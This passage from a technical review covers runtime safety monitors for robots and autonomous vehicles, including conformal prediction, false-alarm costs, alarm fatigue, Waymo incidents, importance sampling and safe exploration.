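Suppose engineers predict how far the robot drifts when it brakes, and keep 99 tests for calibration. For 90 percent coverage, they take the 90th smallest error, say 4 cm, and use the prediction plus or minus 4 cm as the interval for every new case. If a new case is exchangeable with the calibration cases, meaning that any order of the 100 is equally likely, its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 90 percent chance of being among the lowest 90. This is true even if the predictor is an overconfident neural network, because a poor predictor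 has large errors on the calibration set, which make the intervals wide. With fewer than nine calibration tests, the required rank is higher than the number of tests, so the interval is infinite.

The guarantee is an average over all the cases the robot is likely to meet. If the interval contains the true value 91 percent of the time in common states and never in states that make up 1 percent of operation, the overall coverage is

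$$0.99 \times 0.91 + 0.01 \times 0 \approx 0.90$$

and the method has kept its promise. Barber and colleagues give a medical example, in which predictions with 95 percent coverage overall could be wrong for every patient under 25. The simple version above makes such a pattern more likely, because the interval has the same width everywhere while the predictor's errors are usually largest where it had little training data.

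A guarantee about the average miss rate depends on which cases are averaged. In *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing*, Feldman, Harp and colleagues (2025) built a monitor that warns test pilots a quarter of a second before an aircraft's sideways acceleration exceeds a limit. They calibrated it only on simulated flights that became unsafe, so the many safe flights could not lower the average miss rate. In tests with ten separately trained versions and 500 flights, the miss rate stayed below the chosen limit. They calibrated each version on 50 unsafe flights, so any miss-rate limit below one in 51 would make the alarm sound constantly. The monitor could still miss one kind of failure every time if that kind is a small enough share of all failures. The guarantee also requires the real aircraft to resemble a random draw from the simulated ones.

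*Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) takes the opposite approach, with a failure monitor for robots that turn camera images and written instructions into movements. The paper calibrates the monitor on successful runs, which limits false alarms on similar runs but does not guarantee a limit on missed failures. The calibration runs cannot include tasks the robot has never seen, so even the limit on false alarms may not hold for those tasks.

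### Why no method can cover every input

A method that gave 90 percent coverage at every input would solve the problem of rare states, but it would need further assumptions to be useful. Barber and colleagues restate an earlier proof that if a method guarantees this coverage for every possible distribution, its intervals have infinite expected length at almost every input that has no chance of recurring exactly. The robot will never brake at exactly the same speed twice, so the data can't rule out a sudden jump in drift at the speed it is about to try. Assuming that drift changes smoothly would rule this out, but the guarantee would then depend on that assumption, much as a Gaussian process depends on its length scale.

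Requiring coverage only for groups above a minimum size does not help much. If engineers want 90 percent coverage in every group that makes up at least 1 percent of operation, they can get it by requiring 99.9 percent coverage overall, since the allowed miss rate is then 10 percent of 1 percent. Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do substantially better. With normally distributed errors, the resulting intervals are about twice as wide as those for 90 percent coverage overall. Whatever the error distribution, the intervals are finite only if the calibration set has at least 999 examples.

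A practical remedy is to choose the groups in advance. Engineers can put dry and oily floors in separate groups and calibrate each on its own data, which guarantees the chosen coverage in both. Lee and Ren (2025), in *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control*, point out that each group needs enough observations to give an informative interval. Inputs that recur exactly, such as the states of a finite Markov model, could each form their own group, but a state with fewer than nine calibration examples would get an infinite interval at 90 percent coverage. Without further assumptions, a monitor that has to guarantee coverage in each rare state still has very wide intervals there.

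Lee and Ren propose a compromise that controls how unevenly the misses are spread. One version averages the miss rate over nearby inputs, then limits the root mean square of the result. Squaring gives more weight to places where the method nearly always fails. For example, a method might miss 9 percent of common cases and every case in a group that makes up 1 percent of operation. Ignoring the local averaging, its root mean square miss rate would be 0.13, so a limit of 0.1 would rule it out. If the group made up only 0.1 percent of operation, the figure would be 0.095, and the method would pass.

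### Adaptive conformal monitors

Calibration data also go out of date when conditions change. One response is to give more weight to the calibration examples that most resemble the new conditions. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tried this on four classifiers that screen prompts for harmful content. For three of them, the weighting step failed without any sign that it had. Compressing the inputs to 32 dimensions raised coverage by 33 percentage points for one classifier and 20.5 points for another, but Leong measured this for only one of the study's five kinds of change.

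Adaptive conformal prediction doesn't try to model the change. It adjusts the permitted miss rate $\alpha_t$ after each step:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - e_t)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the target miss rate, and $e_t$ is 1 if the last interval missed the true value and 0 otherwise. *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (Lin, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) uses a target of 10 percent and $\gamma = 0.005$. Each miss therefore lowers the permitted miss rate by 0.45 percentage points, which widens the next intervals, and each success raises it by 0.05 points.

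This limits the average miss rate over time without assuming anything about the data. Under these settings, the average over $T$ steps can exceed 10 percent by at most $21/T$. After 200 steps, the longest run in one of their two case studies, that excess is at most 10.5 percentage points, so the average miss rate could be as high as 20.5 percent. The misses can also all occur in the same kind of place. In the tests, Lin and colleagues saw sudden drops when a car reached difficult parts of the course, such as sharp corners.

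One case study used a small simulated racing car that steers through hallways with a laser distance sensor, and the other used a car on a track with other vehicles. The monitor predicts the car's path over the next five steps and raises an alarm if the interval around the predicted safety margin includes a violation. The table gives the share of violations that each monitor missed under conditions absent from the training data.

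| Method | Five sensor rays missing | Heavy sensor noise | Five other vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction without an interval | 52% | 21% | 18% |
| Standard conformal | 44% | 10% | 10% |
| Conformal with allowance for a limited shift | 55% | 37% | 23% |
| Adaptive conformal | 44% | 4% | 3% |
| Adaptive conformal with retraining | 6% | 2% | 2% |

The standard method fell below its target coverage. So did the version that allows for a limited shift, because the actual shift was much larger than that limit. The adaptive method kept its coverage within the guaranteed bounds. Yet with five sensor rays missing, it failed to detect 44 percent of violations, no fewer than the standard method. This can happen when an interval contains the true safety margin most of the time and the exceptions fall mainly in the moments before a collision.

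Most of the improvement in that case came from retraining the path predictor on the situations where it had made large errors. Under heavy noise, adaptive intervals also lowered the share of alarms that were correct from 79 percent with the standard method to 61 percent, and retraining brought it back to 79 percent. But retraining requires data from the new conditions, so the car must first drive in them with the old predictor.

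## What caution costs in false alarms and unfinished work

A monitor can interrupt too much work to be practical, even if all its intervals contain the true values. Each alarm leads to a detour, an abandoned task or a demand on somebody's time, and a cautious monitor raises one whenever the system enters a state that is rare in the training data. Engineers can use the model's training records to estimate how often this will happen.

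### How often a system meets an unseen state

The Good-Turing rule, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and goes back to Alan Turing, estimates the share of future visits that will be to states missing from the record. It divides the number of states seen exactly once, $N_1$, by the total number of visits, $n$. If 120 of a warehouse robot's 10,000 recorded visits were to states seen exactly once, the rule estimates that about 1.2 percent of its future visits will be to unseen states. The reason is that if we remove one visit at random from the record, its state is missing from the other 9,999 only if the robot saw that state exactly once, which is true of 120 of the 10,000 visits.

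The estimate is fairly accurate for a record of this size. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the worst-case mean squared error at just under $0.62/n$, or a typical error of 0.8 percentage points for 10,000 visits. If the record also contains 60 states seen exactly twice, the typical error is only about 0.15 points. But a record with no once-seen states gives an estimate of zero, which can't be taken literally. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) notes that no estimator can achieve a small relative error for every possible distribution.

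The rule also assumes that visits are independent, but a robot's successive states depend on each other. If the robot spends five time steps in an unusual spot and each step counts as a visit, that state isn't counted among those seen once, and the estimate is too low. *Just Wing It* (2024) studies how to estimate the unseen share from such Markov sequences. A simple precaution is to count separate entries into a state instead of time steps.

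A state can keep triggering alarms long after the first visit. With a uniform prior and a threshold of 0.3, the alarm in a state without failures lasts until the eighth clean visit, so engineers need the share of visits to states seen seven times or fewer. The Good-Turing rule extends to this case. The share of future visits to states seen exactly $r$ times is about

$$\frac{(r+1)\,N_{r+1}}{n}$$

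Suppose the robot saw 120 states once, 60 twice and 40 three times, with about $120/r$ states seen $r$ times. The states it never saw then account for about 1.2 percent of future visits, as does each group of states seen one to seven times. Together, these eight groups account for 9.6 percent.

### Alarms per day

Suppose that the robot makes 2,000 visits a day under the same conditions as before, that 1 percent of its visits to unfamiliar states would end in a violation, and that a person needs two minutes to check each alarm.

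| Where the monitor raises an alarm | Share of visits | Alarms per day | False alarms per day | Checking time per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States never seen | 1.2% | 24 | 23.8 | 48 minutes |
| States seen at most seven times | 9.6% | 192 | 190 | 6.4 hours |

Under the second rule, each robot would take up most of one person's working day. In both rows, 99 percent of the alarms are false, because that share depends only on the true risk in the states that trigger them. The width of the intervals determines how many alarms there are. If the average risk in unfamiliar states were 30 percent, 70 percent of the alarms would be false.

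Both shares should fall as the robot gains experience. If the record doubles but still contains about 120 states seen once, and the other groups also stay about the same size, both shares halve. But the shares fall only if the robot enters the unfamiliar states. If it takes a detour after every alarm, the visit counts for those states never rise and the alarms continue.

A monitor that checks a run many times has many chances to interrupt it. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) therefore counts a safe sequence as a false alarm if the monitor raises an alarm at any step. With a false positive rate of 1 percent per step and independent errors, a monitor would interrupt about 30 percent of safe runs lasting 35 steps.

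### ProbGuard in driving

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2025), in *ProbGuard*, measured both false alarms and unfinished work for a monitor that learns a Markov model from little data. In their version of August 2026, they describe each situation by a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the agent is in the kitchen. Each combination of answers is a state. They record 30 runs, or traces, for each scenario and count how often one state follows another. To avoid treating a rare transition as impossible, they add one imaginary observation to every transition that domain knowledge allows:

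$$\hat P(s_j \mid s_i) = \frac{n_{ij}+1}{n_i+k_i}$$

Here $n_{ij}$ is the number of recorded transitions from $s_i$ to $s_j$, $n_i$ is the total number from $s_i$, and $k_i$ is the number of allowed next states. The estimate is the posterior mean under a uniform Dirichlet prior, which makes it more cautious in some rarely visited states. If a state has three allowed successors, one of them unsafe, and the agent has left it only once, to a safe one, the estimated probability of the unsafe transition is 25 percent.

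ProbGuard uses the learned model to calculate the probability that the run will stay safe from the current state onwards. It intervenes if this probability is below a required level, so with a required level of 0.7, it intervenes when the risk exceeds 30 percent.

The simulated driving tests used Apollo, a self-driving system that combines neural networks with hand-written rules. For these tests, Wang and colleagues replaced smoothing with raw frequencies. They measured how long before a violation the warning came in seven dangerous scenarios, and the false positive rate on safe runs from six other scenarios.

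| Required probability of staying safe | Alarm when risk exceeds | False positive rate | Average warning time, by scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 0.01 to 15.8 seconds |
| 0.5 | 50% | 75% | 0.01 to 23.0 seconds |
| 0.7 | 30% | 100% | 0.8 to 38.7 seconds |

The monitor gave some warning of every violation at all three levels. But the 38.7 seconds of warning at the strictest level is weak evidence that it can predict violations, since a monitor that raised an alarm at the start of every run would have the same false positive rate and warn earlier. At the level without false alarms, the average warning was under a second in three of the seven scenarios, which may be too little time to brake.

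One left-turn scenario shows how a modest change in the threshold can have such a large effect. The estimated collision risk for a slow-moving car was 47 percent with no priority traffic ahead and 57 percent when another vehicle had priority. A 70 percent threshold triggers no alarm in either state, a 50 percent threshold triggers one only when another vehicle has priority, and a 30 percent threshold triggers one in both. Wang and colleagues attribute the false positives mainly to the strict threshold and partly to errors in the learned model. They do not give the number of safe runs, so the false-positive percentages may be based on only a few cases.

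### Household tasks

In the household tests, a language model controlled a simulated robot that handled objects and appliances. When ProbGuard raised an alarm, it either stopped the run or re-prompted the model, adding a description of the danger to the model's instructions and letting it continue. The last column of the table does not come from the study. It gives what the completion rate would be if runs were cancelled at random before they started, until the share of unsafe runs was as low as with ProbGuard.

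| Response to an alarm | Required probability of staying safe | Unsafe | Completed | Completed with random cancellations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | none | 40.63% | 59.38% | 59% |
| Stop | 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% | 43% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% | 31% |
| Stop | 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% | 8% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% | 4% |
| Re-prompt | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% | 21% |

The strictest stopping rule prevented nearly all unsafe outcomes, but about 87 percent of runs ended with neither an unsafe outcome nor a finished task. It outperformed random cancellation by only about six percentage points of completed tasks. The last increase in strictness, which raised the required probability from 0.7 to 0.9, lost the most completed tasks for each unsafe outcome it prevented, almost four compared with about 1.3 for the increase from 0.5 to 0.7.

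Re-prompting kept four fifths of the original completions and cut unsafe outcomes by about two thirds. It used the same monitor and threshold as the strictest stopping rule, so the difference between their results comes from the response to the alarm. Re-prompting left more than five times as many unsafe outcomes as stopping did, and would be a poor choice where one of them could kill someone.

ProbGuard uses point estimates, so wide intervals can't explain these losses. A strict threshold and a rough model were enough to cause them. An interval monitor trained on the same 30 traces would raise more alarms at the same threshold, although using intervals raised the average false positive rate by only 4.3 points on Skurka and colleagues' two-robot system.

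The language model was GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024 that is far weaker than current ones. A newer model might behave unsafely less often and make better use of a warning, so the completion rates are a poor guide to how much such a monitor would hinder an agent's work today.

### What thirty traces can support

Wang and colleagues also calculated how many traces they would need to estimate risk to within 10 percentage points of its true value with 95 percent confidence. For the single property that ProbGuard checks at runtime, estimating from raw frequencies takes between 185 and 1,016 traces. Hoeffding's inequality gives the lower figure when applied to one probability. With 30 traces, the same formula allows an error of up to 25 points, which is more than the gap between the thresholds in the driving test. For a state that appears in only five traces, the error could be as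 large as 61 points.

A stronger guarantee, which covers many properties at once and uses smoothing, requires between 530 and about 100,000 traces in the household tasks, depending on how much the model magnifies errors. If the model can magnify an error in one transition probability up to $B$ times in the final risk, the transition probabilities must be accurate to within $0.1/B$. In the household models, $B$ was at most 481, so the hardest case requires an accuracy of about 0.0002.

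In the driving models, $B$ was between 10 million and 100 million, which makes the stronger guarantee impractical. The car stays in the same state from one control cycle to the next with a probability above 99.9 percent, and transitions to other states can have probabilities below 1 in 100,000. Suppose the car leaves a state safely with a probability of 1 in 100,000 per cycle and by crashing with the same probability, for an eventual crash risk of 50 percent. If the crash probability is really 2 in 100,000 per cycle, a difference too small to notice, the eventual risk is 67 percent.

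Wang and colleagues argue that the monitor was useful in practice with far fewer traces than a certificate would need. Their claim is reasonable for the household tests, where they measured outcomes directly. But the risk estimates are too imprecise to justify a threshold like 30 or 50 percent in advance, so anyone using the monitor would have to choose the threshold by trial and error.

### Choosing a threshold from the costs

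If the risk estimates are reliable, the costs of the possible outcomes determine the threshold. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the general rule, which for a monitor is

$$q^* = \frac{c_{\text{false alarm}} - c_{\text{safe}}}{(c_{\text{false alarm}} - c_{\text{safe}}) + (c_{\text{miss}} - c_{\text{correct alarm}})}$$

Here $c_{\text{safe}}$ is the cost of continuing when nothing goes wrong. The monitor should raise an alarm if the risk is at least $q^*$. In the loading bay, a violation costs €1,000 and a detour costs €300 whether or not it was necessary, so $q^*$ is 300/(300 + 1,000 − 300), or 0.3, the same threshold as before.

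A common mistake is to treat a correct alarm as having no cost. The formula would then give 300/1,300, or 0.23, and the robot would take detours that cost more than they save. Elkan found the same mistake in a well-known dataset on bank loans, whose cost table includes a cost for refusing a good customer but none for refusing a bad one. The bank's cash flow is the same after either refusal, and the profit lost by refusing the good customer is already counted as the gain from approving that customer.

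Elkan recommends finding the best threshold by experiment when the estimates rank cases correctly but are too high or too low. This applies to a cautious monitor, whose estimates are deliberately high.

A milder fallback changes the answer. If it costs $c$ per use and prevents a share $e$ of violations that would each cost $V$, the formula reduces to $q^* = c/(eV)$. The table uses the bay's posterior mean risk of 0.17 and invented costs for two alternatives to the detour.

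| Response | Cost each time | Violations prevented | Threshold | Expected cost in the bay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue normally | €0 | 0% | none | €167 |
| Slow down | €20 | 80% | 0.025 | €53 |
| Wait for a person | €60 | 95% | 0.063 | €68 |
| Take the detour | €300 | 100% | 0.30 | €300 |

Slowing down is the cheapest response on average. A cautious monitor that used the upper end of the bay's credible interval, 0.41, would wait for a person instead, which adds only €15 to the expected cost. If the detour were the only fallback, the same caution would add €133. So a wide interval is much less expensive when the system has a cheaper fallback than abandoning its route.

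### When a false alarm costs more than it saves

Robot experiments have produced cases in which never intervening was the cheapest policy. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, studied simulated robot arms that follow written instructions. They saved the complete state of the simulation at many points, then restarted it 128,340 times to compare continuing with a scripted recovery movement. From the records of ordinary runs, they also calculated the highest false positive rate at which stopping and starting again would be worthwhile:

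$$f^* = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{d\,S}{L}$$

Here $p$ is the share of runs that fail, $d$ is the share of failures the monitor detects, $S$ is the average saving from a detected failure, and $L$ is the cost of a false alarm. Costs are measured in resets, and a typical successful run costs a tenth of a reset.

In one test, 13.7 percent of runs failed, and a monitor that checked for lack of progress detected 88 percent of the failures. Each detection came late and saved only 0.09 resets, while each false alarm added about 1.24 because the robot had to start again. The monitor would therefore have been worth using only with a false positive rate of at most 1.0 percent, but its actual rate was 7.25 percent. Even for a monitor that detected every failure immediately, the highest worthwhile false positive rate would be only 2.0 to 3.3 percent across the two main tests.

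No monitor was shown to have a lower cost than never intervening in those tests. Replacing the reset with the scripted recovery cut the extra cost by a factor of 3 to 13, but still no monitor was shown to help. When the researchers chose thresholds to minimise cost, five of eight configurations raised no alarms. Monitoring was more useful when failures were common. With a weaker robot controller, one type of monitor reduced costs in three of six tests, and the largest reduction came where 34 percent of runs failed.

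All 262 failures in the study were timeouts, so missing one wasted a few seconds and broke nothing. This makes the result a poor guide to safety. If each failure in the first test also caused damage equivalent to two resets, and every correct alarm came early enough to prevent it, the monitor could have a false positive rate of up to about 19 percent and still be worth using.

A monitor's false positive rate in use may also be well above the target set during calibration. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues aimed for 5 percent, but one monitor reached 26.5 percent on new tasks. In *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026), a robot monitor that kept learning had a rate of 8 to 9 percent in ordinary simulated tests and 19 to 37 percent when several changes in conditions were combined. The test on a real robot had only five calibration runs, too few to set a 10 percent limit.

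### How people respond to frequent false alarms

Many monitors pass their alarms to a person, who may stop taking them seriously. Designers of safety alarms usually set thresholds very low to miss as little as possible, so most of the alarms are false. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* describes the resulting "cry wolf phenomenon", in which operators trust the alarms less, respond more slowly and ignore more of them.

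Shops are an extreme example. *A systematic review of tagging as a method to reduce theft* cites a study in which staff responded to only 18 percent of 4,000 alarms from security tags, and another in which up to 93 percent of alarms were false. People guarding against a collision would probably respond more often, because shop staff risk little by ignoring an alarm.

Experiments with drivers are more relevant, but their results are mixed. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* cites simulator studies in which drivers obeyed a warning system less when it gave more false alarms, and others in which compliance hardly changed. In its own second experiment, participants ignored the warnings whether or not they were fairly reliable. One earlier study found that false alarms had an advantage, because drivers who had learned to ignore the system were less affected when it missed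 a hazard.

Warning earlier can cause more false alarms. *Exploring False Warnings and Modalities for Emergency Vehicle Alerts* points out that an early alert leaves more time for the threat to disappear, in which case the driver experiences a false alarm. A monitor with a long horizon has the same problem.

A high share of false alarms does not make a system useless, however. According to *Comparing panic alarm systems for high-risk domestic abuse victims*, between 94 and 99 percent of police responses to alarms in the United States are to false alarms, yet some researchers consider burglar alarms the most effective measure against burglary. An alarm can deter burglars even if the police come too late. A robot's monitor lacks this benefit because it cannot deter a hazard such as an oily floor.

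The loss of trust can cancel the advantage of a more sensitive monitor. Suppose one monitor detects 80 percent of dangers and operators act on 90 percent of its alarms, so they prevent 72 percent of violations. A more cautious monitor that detects 99 percent of dangers prevents more violations only if operators act on at least 73 percent of its alarms.

People can also be willing to respond but too busy. In December 2025, a power cut disabled traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its robotaxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask for confirmation before they proceed. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and their requests created a backlog. Some cars waited so long that they added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced the confirmation rule "out of an abundance of caution" and then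 changed its software so that cars would cross more decisively during an outage.

An operator could not have predicted this backlog from the average number of alarms per day, because one unusual event affected many cars at once. If staff can answer 60 requests an hour and 100 arrive each hour, 80 are waiting after two hours, and the next car waits 80 minutes. An operator that relies on people to resolve alarms must therefore plan for the worst hour, or give the cars a fallback that works without a human response.

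### Keeping a system out of poorly sampled states

Engineers can avoid many alarms by barring a robot from states where it has too little data. The robot then plans a different route before it sets off, instead of stopping halfway. But barring states can affect many routes even if the robot rarely visits them. If a route includes 20 independent visits and 1.2 percent of visits are to unseen states, 21 percent of routes include at least one unseen state. Barring every state seen seven times or fewer would affect 87 percent of routes. These figures would be lower if the rare states were close together, for example in one part of the warehouse.

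A ban also works only if the system can recognise what it has to avoid. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from operating or testing autonomous cars on the state's freeways. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports that three cars had entered an active construction closure, despite restrictions and corrections that followed similar incidents in May. Another car appeared to try to pass a police traffic break. According to Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026), Waymo said the construction-zone incidents caused no injuries or collisions.

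These cars were not cautious enough and continued when they should have stopped. Waymo then paused freeway driving throughout the United States. It had offered this in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). A ban limited to construction zones would have depended on the cars recognising such zones, which they had failed to do. Any car with a map can avoid freeways, but the broader ban also rules out long stretches of road with no construction.

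Temporary limits disrupt service less when the danger is predictable. ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026) reports that Waymo suspended its Bay Area service from 23 November 2026 because severe storms and unusually high tides were forecast. City officials had asked people to avoid unnecessary travel, so the company probably lost fewer rides than in an ordinary week. For emergencies that nobody has forecast, California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* describes rules that let local officials declare a zone that autonomous vehicles must leave and may not enter.

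The freeway ban will remain until Waymo shows the DMV that it has corrected the problem. Because the order covers testing as well as passenger service, Waymo cannot collect the evidence by driving autonomously on California's freeways and will have to get it elsewhere, such as in simulation or on closed courses.

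## Narrowing the intervals that matter

More data would narrow any interval, but ordinary operation produces most of its data in states where the intervals are already narrow. If a warehouse robot meets a certain state once in 10,000 steps, 100 visits to that state take about a million steps, or 500 days at 2,000 steps a day. Halving the interval's width after that would take about three million more steps.

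Some wide intervals don't make the risk estimate uncertain. Suppose a rarely used aisle has two exits, and the risk is 1 percent beyond either of them. Even if the model's interval for the probability of taking the left exit runs from 0 to 1, the risk is still 1 percent. If the risk beyond the left exit were 40 percent, the same interval would allow any overall risk from 1 to 40 percent. Engineers with a limited budget should therefore collect data where a wide interval makes the risk estimate uncertain.

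### The refinement loop

Skurka and colleagues build this idea into the way their monitor learns. During learning, they compute the lowest risk the interval model permits as well as the highest, and treat a wide gap between the two as a sign of missing data. The procedure is a loop:

1. Start with an interval of almost 0 to 1 for every possible transition.
2. Draw a set of test sequences of readings, and compute the lowest and highest risk for each.
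3. Stop if the average gap is below a chosen limit, which ranged from 0.001 to 0.1 in the experiments.
4. Otherwise, take each sequence with a gap above the limit and cut it at evenly spaced points. For each cut, work out which states fit the readings so far, and pick some of them at random according to their probability.
5. Start new simulated runs from those states, and update the intervals with the linear rule described earlier.
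6. Keep the sequences with wide gaps, add fresh ones, and return to step 2.

A gap can be wide because the model leaves it uncertain which state the system has reached, or how dangerous that state is. Skurka and colleagues also tried a version that checks which is the cause. It picks a random state that fits the whole sequence and computes the lowest and highest risk from that state. If the two are far apart, the new runs start where the sequence ends; if they are close, the runs start from the beginning, to learn how the system gets there. On average, this version was only marginally better.

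Starting simulations in the rare state could in principle require far fewer steps. A hundred such runs of 25 steps each take 2,500 steps instead of a million. In a Markov model this does not bias the estimates, because the next step does not depend on how the system reached that state.

The same argument fails if the model merges different situations into one state. In the earlier aisle example, the robot fails on 5 percent of visits when the floor is dry and 60 percent when it is oily, and the average risk is just under 6 percent. If half of the extra runs start on an oily floor, a model that does not record oil will learn a risk of 32.5 percent.

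### Where refinement helped

The measured savings were far smaller than in the 100-run example. The clearest gain came on a simplified, 2,161-state version of the two-robot system, where refinement let the learner produce an equally good monitor after exploring about two thirds as many states. On the small landing model, refinement made little difference. Skurka and colleagues leave open when refinement is worthwhile. The gains may be modest because few states in these systems are as rare as one step in 10,000, so ordinary runs already reach most states.

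Large systems remained a problem even with refinement. Refinement brought the monitor closer to the ideal on the landing model with 10,760 states and on a simplified version of the landing model with 21,520 states, but no method learned a reasonable monitor for either.

Stopping learning when the average gap falls below a limit can also hide the cases that most need data. If five of 500 test sequences have a gap of 0.8 and the rest have a gap of 0.001, the average is 0.009. With a limit of 0.01, learning stops even though the risk in those five cases is still almost unknown. Requiring the largest gap to fall below the limit would prevent this, but learning would take longer.

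### Importance sampling

Refinement changes where a simulated run starts, while importance sampling changes what happens during the run. Engineers alter the simulator so that rare events happen often, then give each run a weight that corrects for the change. If a run $u$ has probability $p(u)$ in the normal simulator and $q(u)$ in the altered one, the estimated probability of failure from $N$ altered runs is

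$$\hat P = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(u_i)\,\frac{p(u_i)}{q(u_i)}$$

where $f(u_i)$ is 1 if the run ends in failure and 0 otherwise. The altered simulator must be able to produce every failure that the normal one can.

Suppose the robot crashes only if its wheels slip and its brakes then fail, and each of these has a probability of 1 in 100. The true crash probability is 1 in 10,000, so 1,000 normal runs would probably contain no crash at all. Now suppose engineers raise both probabilities to one half. On average, 1,000 altered runs would give these results:

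| Outcome | Runs | Weight of each run | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|
| No slip | 500 | 1.98 | 990 |
| Slip, brakes hold | 250 | 0.0396 | 9.9 |
| Slip, brakes fail | 250 | 0.0004 | 0.1 |

The weighted counts reproduce the correct probabilities. The typical error in the crash probability is about 5 percent of its value, and a normal simulator would need about 3.3 million runs to match that accuracy.

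*Predictive Runtime Verification of Stochastic Systems* (Babaee Cheshmeahmadrezaee, 2019) uses such weights instead of ordinary counts to learn a Markov model for a monitor. The test system was a protocol that sends a file in 64 chunks and retries each chunk at most twice. The monitor had to predict the sender's failure to report success, which happens in roughly 17 of every 10,000 normal runs. When 1,000 models each learned from 10,000 normal runs, their training sets contained between 6 and 34 failures, and their predictions varied widely. A model that learned from 1,000 weighted runs, half of them failures, followed the true probability almost exactly.

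The thesis also compared the distribution of failure probabilities across each learned model's states with the correct distribution. The largest difference between the two cumulative distributions was 0.19 with importance sampling and 0.63 without it, even though the ordinary model had ten times as many runs and a hand-picked, typical number of failures. This measure cannot detect whether a model has swapped the risks of two states. The experiment covered only one protocol.

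Importance sampling only removes the error that comes from having too few simulated failures. Engineers need the brake failure rate to calculate the weights, and they have to get it from another source. If they use 1 in 100 and the real rate is 3 in 100, the estimated crash probability will be a third of the true value, however many runs they do. Babaee Cheshmeahmadrezaee acknowledges that the weights are much harder to obtain when the runs come from a real system. Skurka and colleagues did not use the version in *Accelerated Learning of Predictive Runtime Monitors for Rare Failure* (2019) because it requires a modified simulation that makes rare events more likely by a known amount.

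The usual interval formulas also don't work for weighted counts. The 500 runs with a slip have a total weight of only 10, so a formula that treated the weights as visits would give an interval as wide as if there had been ten visits.

Long runs cause another problem, because the weight of a run is a product over all its steps. Suppose engineers raise the probability of a slip from 1 percent to one half at each of 35 steps. A run without slips then has a weight of about 24 billion, but only one run in 34 billion has no slips. Almost any practical number of runs will include no such run, and the estimates will be badly wrong. Zhao and Chen (2025), in *When Machine Learning Meets Importance Sampling*, describe this as exploding variance. They study queues in telecommunication networks, and replace the weight of the whole run with one based on how often the system is in each state over the long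 term.

Another remedy is to alter the simulator differently in different states. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) trains a model to choose the disturbances. In one example, the model learned to push a system further in the direction it was already leaning. This produced several kinds of failure, while every normal run in the comparison was safe.

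### Sharing data between states

A rare state may have a common cause of failure with a state the robot visits often. Schnitzer and colleagues use this when two transitions depend on the same parameter in the same way, such as the strength of the wind. They add up the counts and calculate one interval for both:

$$\hat p = \frac{k_1+k_2}{N_1+N_2}$$

Here $N_1$ and $N_2$ are the numbers of visits to the two states, and $k_1$ and $k_2$ are the numbers of times the transition followed. Sharing parameters between transitions can greatly reduce the number of values to learn. Their drone model has 86,912 transitions but only 15 parameters. If engineers already know a parameter and its effect exactly, they can replace its interval with a single number.

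If every failure in the loading bay and the corridor comes from the same worn wheels, and the wheels slip equally often in both places, the two records can be combined into one of 101 failures in 1,010 visits. The upper end of the bay's credible interval then falls from 0.41 to 0.12, which is below the alarm threshold of 0.3, so the alarm stops. The corridor's interval hardly changes.

Combining the data can hide a serious danger if the two risks differ. If the robot fails on all of its next ten visits to the bay, the upper end of the combined interval rises only to 0.13, because the corridor's 1,000 visits far outnumber the visits to the bay. Engineers can reduce this effect by counting the corridor's data as a small number of imaginary visits to the bay, for example 20 visits with two failures.

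| Use of the corridor's data | Upper end for the bay now | After ten more visits, all failures |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.41 | 0.74 |
| Counted as 20 visits | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| Combined in full | 0.12 | 0.13 |

With limited sharing, the alarm stops now but returns if the bay proves more dangerous than the corridor. The choice of 20 is a judgement about how similar the two places are, and the ten original visits to the bay provide little evidence for it.

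Similar appearance is a poor reason to share data between objects. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that has to push past bottles on a table without tipping them over. The bottles look identical but differ in weight and friction, so the robot learns a separate model for each one. It does share data between different positions of the same bottle by recording its own position relative to the bottle, so what it learns by touching a bottle still applies after the bottle has moved.

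### Exploring from known states

A robot can also collect the missing data while it works, provided it starts somewhere safe and expands its range gradually. Shinde and colleagues give every location a danger value, which must stay below a limit, and use a Gaussian process to estimate the value and its upper and lower bounds. The robot may enter a location if the upper bound is below the limit and must stay out if the lower bound is above it. Otherwise, the location may be safe, but the robot needs more evidence before entering.

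The robot gets this evidence from inside the area it may already enter. Suppose the limit is 4, the upper bound at a known spot is 2, and the danger value can rise by at most 1 per metre. Everything within 2 metres of that spot is then safe. If the robot measures the danger at the edge of that circle and finds an upper bound of 2.5, the safe area extends another 1.5 metres in that direction. To avoid measuring everywhere, the robot chooses uncertain spots that could reveal a route towards its goal.

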